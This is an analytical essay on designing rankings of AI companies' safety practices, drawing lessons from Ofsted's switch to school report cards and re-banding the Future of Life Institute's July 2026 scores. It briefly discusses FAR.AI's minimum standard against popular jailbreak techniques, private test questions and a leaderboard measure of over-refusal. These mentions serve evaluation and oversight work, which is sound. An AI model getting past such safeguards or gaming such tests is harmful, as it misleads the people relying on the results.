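The British government abolished the overall grade for state schools in September 2024. The official announcement, Education Hub's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024), cites research in which fewer than four in ten parents and only 29% of teachers supported such grades. Whittaker's *Headline Ofsted grades scrapped with immediate effect* quotes Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, calling them "low information for parents and high stakes for schools". Irwin Mitchell's *Understanding Ofsted's reforms* also reports growing concern about the effect of inspections on staff, particularly after the death of a headteacher, Ruth Perry.

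Report cards followed on 10 November 2025. Inspectors now grade six core areas on a five-point scale: urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard and exceptional. They judge safeguarding separately as met or not met, so good teaching cannot compensate for a failure to protect children from harm.

Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026) covers the first 921 full inspections. Schools Week's *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* gives comparable figures for 1,218 inspections under the old framework, just after the overall grade was removed.

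| | Old framework | Report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Areas graded | 4 | 6 |
| Points on the scale | 4 | 5 |
| Schools with the same grade in every area | 62% | 27% |
| Same grade for teaching and for leadership | 90% | 80% |
| Same grade for teaching and for personal development | 67% | 55% |

The fall from 62% to 27% exaggerates the change, because six grades are less likely to all match than four. The last two rows compare one pair of areas at a time and show a smaller increase in variety, part of which may come from the finer scale. The early figures are also unrepresentative, because the inspected schools were 4% of all state schools and 125 of them had volunteered.

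Variety is also less useful if the differences are small. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that inspectors judged only 5% of schools to have both strengths and weaknesses. This fits with Ofsted's figures if most mixed report cards combine the expected standard with only higher or only lower grades. More than half of schools received the expected standard in each of the six areas.

Ofsted's new report cards have not settled the argument over fairness either. *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 inspections and found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to receive low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. Those grades may reflect the schools' intake as well as their work. The current education secretary, Lucy Powell, wants inspections to recognise schools' circumstances differently.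 *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that the chief inspector expects some reforms to come quickly and others next September.

Inspections still put staff under pressure. In a National Governance Association survey, governors reported leadership teams "breaking down" over them, according to Tes' *Ofsted report card inspections are 'brutal', say governors* (2026). Ofsted has commissioned an evaluation, but its interim findings rest on only 253 responses from schools and do not separate primary schools from secondary schools, as former inspectors Richards and Norris point out in *An Alternative Interim Report on School Inspection*.

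Ofsted's experience supports publishing a profile of separate grades, because a single overall grade hid real differences. It also suggests that a profile will not make the individual grades fairer, and that organisations will still feel pressure when a bad result has serious consequences.

### The case for simple grades

People notice simple grades, and a newspaper can fit a C+ in a headline but not 37 indicators. The Welsh school tables and English hospital stars suggest that organisations also respond to such grades.

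But pressure is useful only if it falls on the right organisations. Bird and colleagues warn that wrongly labelling an institution a poor performer can harm morale and recruitment and lead to expensive reorganisations that improve nothing. Similarly, an AI company that drops from fourth place to sixth by chance may spend months fixing the wrong things, while a competitor with worse safeguards ranks above it.

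A rating can still attract attention without exact ranks. "In the lowest of three bands" is as easy to report as "seventh out of nine", and it is much less likely to be wrong. A sensible compromise would be to give each company a broad band as the headline and print its domain grades directly underneath. The band would still depend on how the domains are weighted, and journalists could rebuild the league table from the decimal scores. Raters should publish those scores anyway so that others can test different weights.

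This compromise is based more on reasoning than on evidence about readers. In a YouGov poll that Irwin Mitchell cites, two-thirds of parents preferred report cards to single-word judgements, but that preference does not show that parents understand report cards better or use them to choose better schools. Bird and colleagues called for randomised experiments on how raters publish results, including whether they name institutions.

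An organization that rates AI developers could run a simple test of how to present its results. It would randomly assign readers to see the same results as exact ranks, bands or domain profiles, then ask them which of two companies had better safeguards. For some pairs, the right answer would be that the evidence cannot show which company's were better. A format that made readers confident in an answer for those pairs would be misleading, even if readers liked it.

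### Publishing reviewers' grades

An average doesn't show how much reviewers disagree. Four reviewers who give a company A, A, D and D produce an average of 2.5, as do four who give it B, B, C and C. The first panel is split over whether the company is excellent or poor, while the second agrees that it is middling, so the first panel's average is much less trustworthy.

The Future of Life Institute's confidentiality lets reviewers be frank about companies that might later employ them or fund their research. Publishing their grades anonymously would reveal little more about them than the Institute already does by publishing many of their comments without names. If anonymous grades would still make reviewers identifiable, the Institute could instead publish the number of grades in each domain, along with the highest and lowest. Either option would let outsiders estimate the margin of error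 instead of assuming one.

SaferAI's fuller publication takes more work and exposes its assessors to argument over each of 780 judgements.

### Changing the indicators

Fixed indicators make trends easy to read, but they become outdated as models change, and companies learn to score well on them. Bird and colleagues advise raters to keep definitions the same where possible. When a change is necessary, the rater should record it and assess its effect on the results, or else start a new baseline.

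When a ranking changes its indicators, the clearest way to assess the effect is to score every organisation on both the old and new versions in the year of the change. Suppose a company scores 50 on the old indicators one year, then 47 on the old ones and 38 on the new ones the next. Three of the 12 lost points reflect a decline on the original measure, and nine come from the change in indicators.

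The Future of Life Institute could have done this with little extra work. Its only new indicators in July 2026 were the two in Current Harms, so each reviewer in that domain would have had to give at most eight more grades, one for each returning company, that ignored the new indicators.

Stanford would have had much more to do because it kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged in 2025. Scoring the nine previously assessed companies on the other 91 old indicators would have required 819 extra scores. A random sample of 20 of those indicators would have required only 180, enough to estimate roughly how much the average had really fallen but not to compare individual companies.

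Advance notice of changes also matters. In June, Ofsted's *What you need to know about the September 2026 updates* (2026) announced the changes inspectors would apply from September, and Ofsted now aims to follow the same timetable every year. Such notice gives an AI company time to adopt a new practice, but the company could instead use that time to write a document that merely mentions it.

### Minimum standards and the peer ceiling

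The order of companies in a ranking cannot show whether any of them is good enough. Human uplift trials, for example, are controlled experiments that measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run these trials on the flagship models the institute assessed. Because the omission is common to all nine, it does not affect their order. A list of minimum requirements that included the trials would show that every company failed to meet it.

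A minimum standard is particularly useful for safeguards against misuse, because an attacker can choose the weakest model. If eight models refuse to help with a chemical weapon and a ninth agrees, differences among the eight matter little. FAR.AI therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its ranking. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard defines a set of attacks that any frontier model should withstand and calls only for defences that some developer already uses. A company that falls short therefore cannot reasonably claim that the protection is impossible.

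A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the first version covers popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them, and a skilled attacker may know others. FAR.AI suggests two uses for governments that need only a pass or fail result: requiring the standard when they buy AI systems, and deciding which models to test most closely.

There is still no agreement on what a full standard should contain. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. A fixed minimum may therefore be too strict for a weak model and too lenient for a powerful one. It also encourages companies to stop improving once they pass, so the rater has to keep raising it.

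SaferAI's peer ceiling shows how high a company could score by copying all the best existing provisions. Stelling and colleagues also calculated this ceiling for each dimension.

| Dimension | Median | Anthropic (highest overall) | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 26% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 21% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |

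Anthropic comes first in a ranking, but in every dimension it falls well short of the ceiling set by the commitments companies have already made between them. The gap between the median and this ceiling is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. The ceiling is low for risk analysis, which may be because analysing the risks of advanced AI requires methods that researchers are still developing.

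Both approaches depend on what companies already do, so they can set too low a standard if the whole industry is careless. The peer ceiling can also fall. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and no other company scored more than 25%. If Anthropic dropped that commitment, the ceiling on this criterion would fall to 25%, and every other company would look closer to best practice without having improved. SaferAI could prevent this by using the highest score any company has ever achieved as the ceiling. This ceiling would still reflect the pledges to pause development that four leading companies have since weakened.

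### Checking evidence and withholding test questions

Bird and colleagues write that there is "no security in quantity over quality" in performance data, and they recommend auditing a sample to confirm that indicators measure what they should. Raters of AI companies could do the same with the companies' survey answers. If a company makes 20 statements that can be checked against records, and four are false, a rater that picks five at random and asks for the records has a 72% chance of picking at least one false statement. The company would have to agree to this in advance, without knowing which five the rater would choose. Until companies agree to such audits, raters could at least mark each indicator as tested, documented or only stated by the company.

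Outsiders cannot judge whether private test questions like Gray Swan's are fair. One compromise is to publish some questions and withhold the rest. Scale Labs does this for its FORTRESS leaderboard, which measures how readily models produce harmful content. FAR.AI describes its attacks in general terms but withholds some of them.

Alongside each model's safety score, the FORTRESS leaderboard shows how often the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so the second figure helps readers see whether a model scores well by refusing too much. It also gives a business a better idea of whether it could use the model.

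Keeping criteria secret works less well when raters assess written policies. A company may not think to publish its policy on a subject if it does not know that anyone wants one, and public criteria let smaller companies learn what good practice looks like. Raters should publish these criteria and keep secret only which statements they will check.

### How to score silence

The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how to score a company that publishes nothing on a subject, so part of the company's grade depends on which reviewers it happens to get.

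A fixed rule for missing information should ensure that no company gains by withholding ordinary results. The rater could give no credit where a company publishes nothing, but report how much of the score is unknown. Suppose a company averages 2.0 in four of six domains and publishes nothing relevant to the other two. Its score is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33. If it had earned an A (4.0) in both missing domains, it would have scored 16 ÷ 6 = 2.67. A buyer who sees "1.33, with two domains unknown" has reason to be careful, but not to conclude that the company has bad practices. The company can also see that it could raise its score by publishing results in those two domains.

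Recording unknowns makes the result more complicated, and small companies with few staff to write documents would have more of them. Tests of public models avoid most of this problem because a developer cannot hide a public model's behaviour by not disclosing it.

### Letting companies reply

Companies can correct some of the facts that raters get wrong. Bird and colleagues think institutions should have the right to verify the data about them and see the analysis plan beforehand. Letting companies reply can waste time or turn into a negotiation, but Stanford's 2025 index gained some new disclosures this way.

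Complaints need not overwhelm a rater. Ofsted received 220 complaints about its 4,640 school inspection activities in 2025–26, a rate of about 5%, according to Education Business' *Ofsted releases first annual report since new framework*. An AI rater covering only nine or twelve companies could answer every objection individually. It should let companies correct facts but not bargain over grades, and it should publish each change and the reason for it. Where a company disputes the method, as Mistral does, the rater could publish the objection beside the grade.

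### How the current rankings compare

The following table covers the five rankings that have appeared or changed since December 2025, and so leaves out AI Lab Watch.

| Choice | AI Safety Index (FLI) | SaferAI | Transparency Index (Stanford) | AI Security Leaderboard (FAR.AI) | Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands or exact order | Letters, but also decimal scores in order | Exact percentages | Exact points | Estimated cost in dollars | Exact percentages |
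| Overall grade or profile | Both | Both | Both | Both | Profile by benchmark |
| Individual judgements | Confidential | Published with reasons | Published for each indicator | No reviewer panel | No reviewer panel |
| Change of indicators | 35 kept, 2 added | Scope narrowed after 2024 | 9 of 100 kept unchanged | First edition | First edition |
| Fixed standard | Absolute grading scale | Absolute scale and peer ceiling | Absolute points | Minimal Standard | Absolute failure rates |
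| Evidence | Public record and unchecked survey answers | Published frameworks | Companies' own disclosures | Its own tests | Its own tests |
| Test items or criteria | Mostly known | Known | Known | Some attacks withheld | Questions withheld |
| Silence | Left to reviewers | No credit | No credit in most cases | Does not arise for tested models | Does not arise for tested models |
| Contesting a score | Difficult while grades are confidential | Easier, because reasons are public | Companies respond to initial scores | Others can attack the same models | Difficult while questions are private |

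No ranking makes the more informative choice in every row. SaferAI is the most open about its judgements but draws on the narrowest evidence. Gray Swan's private tests are harder to prepare for but also harder for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute could improve its index most easily, since it already holds the individual grades and decimal domain scores that readers need.

### The July 2026 results as bands

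Readers can use the Institute's published scores to replace its nine places with bands. Here, a new band starts only where the scores of two neighbouring companies differ by more than 0.40, the smallest reliable gap in a single comparison under the error assumed in the earlier calculation. Companies within a band are listed alphabetically.

| Band | Companies | Scores | Published safety framework? | Reason for the boundary below |
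|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 2.01–2.66 | All three | Google DeepMind is 0.69 ahead of Meta |
| Middle (provisional) | Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Meta is 0.44 ahead of Z.ai |
| Lower | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0.33–0.88 | Only xAI | None: no gap between neighbours exceeds 0.22 |

The boundary below Google DeepMind is the firmer one. The gap there is 0.69, and a gap of about 0.63 is enough to be 95% confident about all nine companies at once. If reviewers' errors carried over strongly from one domain to another, that gap might not be enough by itself. But Google DeepMind also has a higher letter grade than Meta in all six domains, and the gap between the top three and the rest was even wider in December 2025.

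The boundary below Meta is much less secure, because the gap of 0.44 barely passes the test for a single comparison and fails the stricter test. In December, Meta scored 0.02 less than Z.ai. A cautious rater would treat Meta's band as provisional until another edition confirmed it.

Anthropic scores 0.38 higher than OpenAI, a gap just too small to justify a line between them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are 0.65 apart, which is enough to separate the two, but OpenAI's score falls between theirs and is too close to both for a line on either side of it. The Institute's own boundary between passing and failing falls between Alibaba Cloud and xAI, but they are only 0.22 apart, so there is no line there either.

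Under the same rule, the December edition would have had two bands, with Meta in the lower one. Four of the eight companies rated in both editions changed position by July, but only Meta would have changed band. Bands would therefore have shown far fewer changes that chance could explain. They would also have hidden the falls in xAI's and DeepSeek's scores, which are harder to attribute to chance, so a rater who uses bands should report large score changes separately.

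The upper band also needs a careful label. Its three companies received a C or C+ on the Institute's absolute scale, and none earned more than a D+ for Existential Safety. They did better than weaker competitors, but calling them "safe", or even giving them three stars, would wrongly suggest that the reviewers recommended them.
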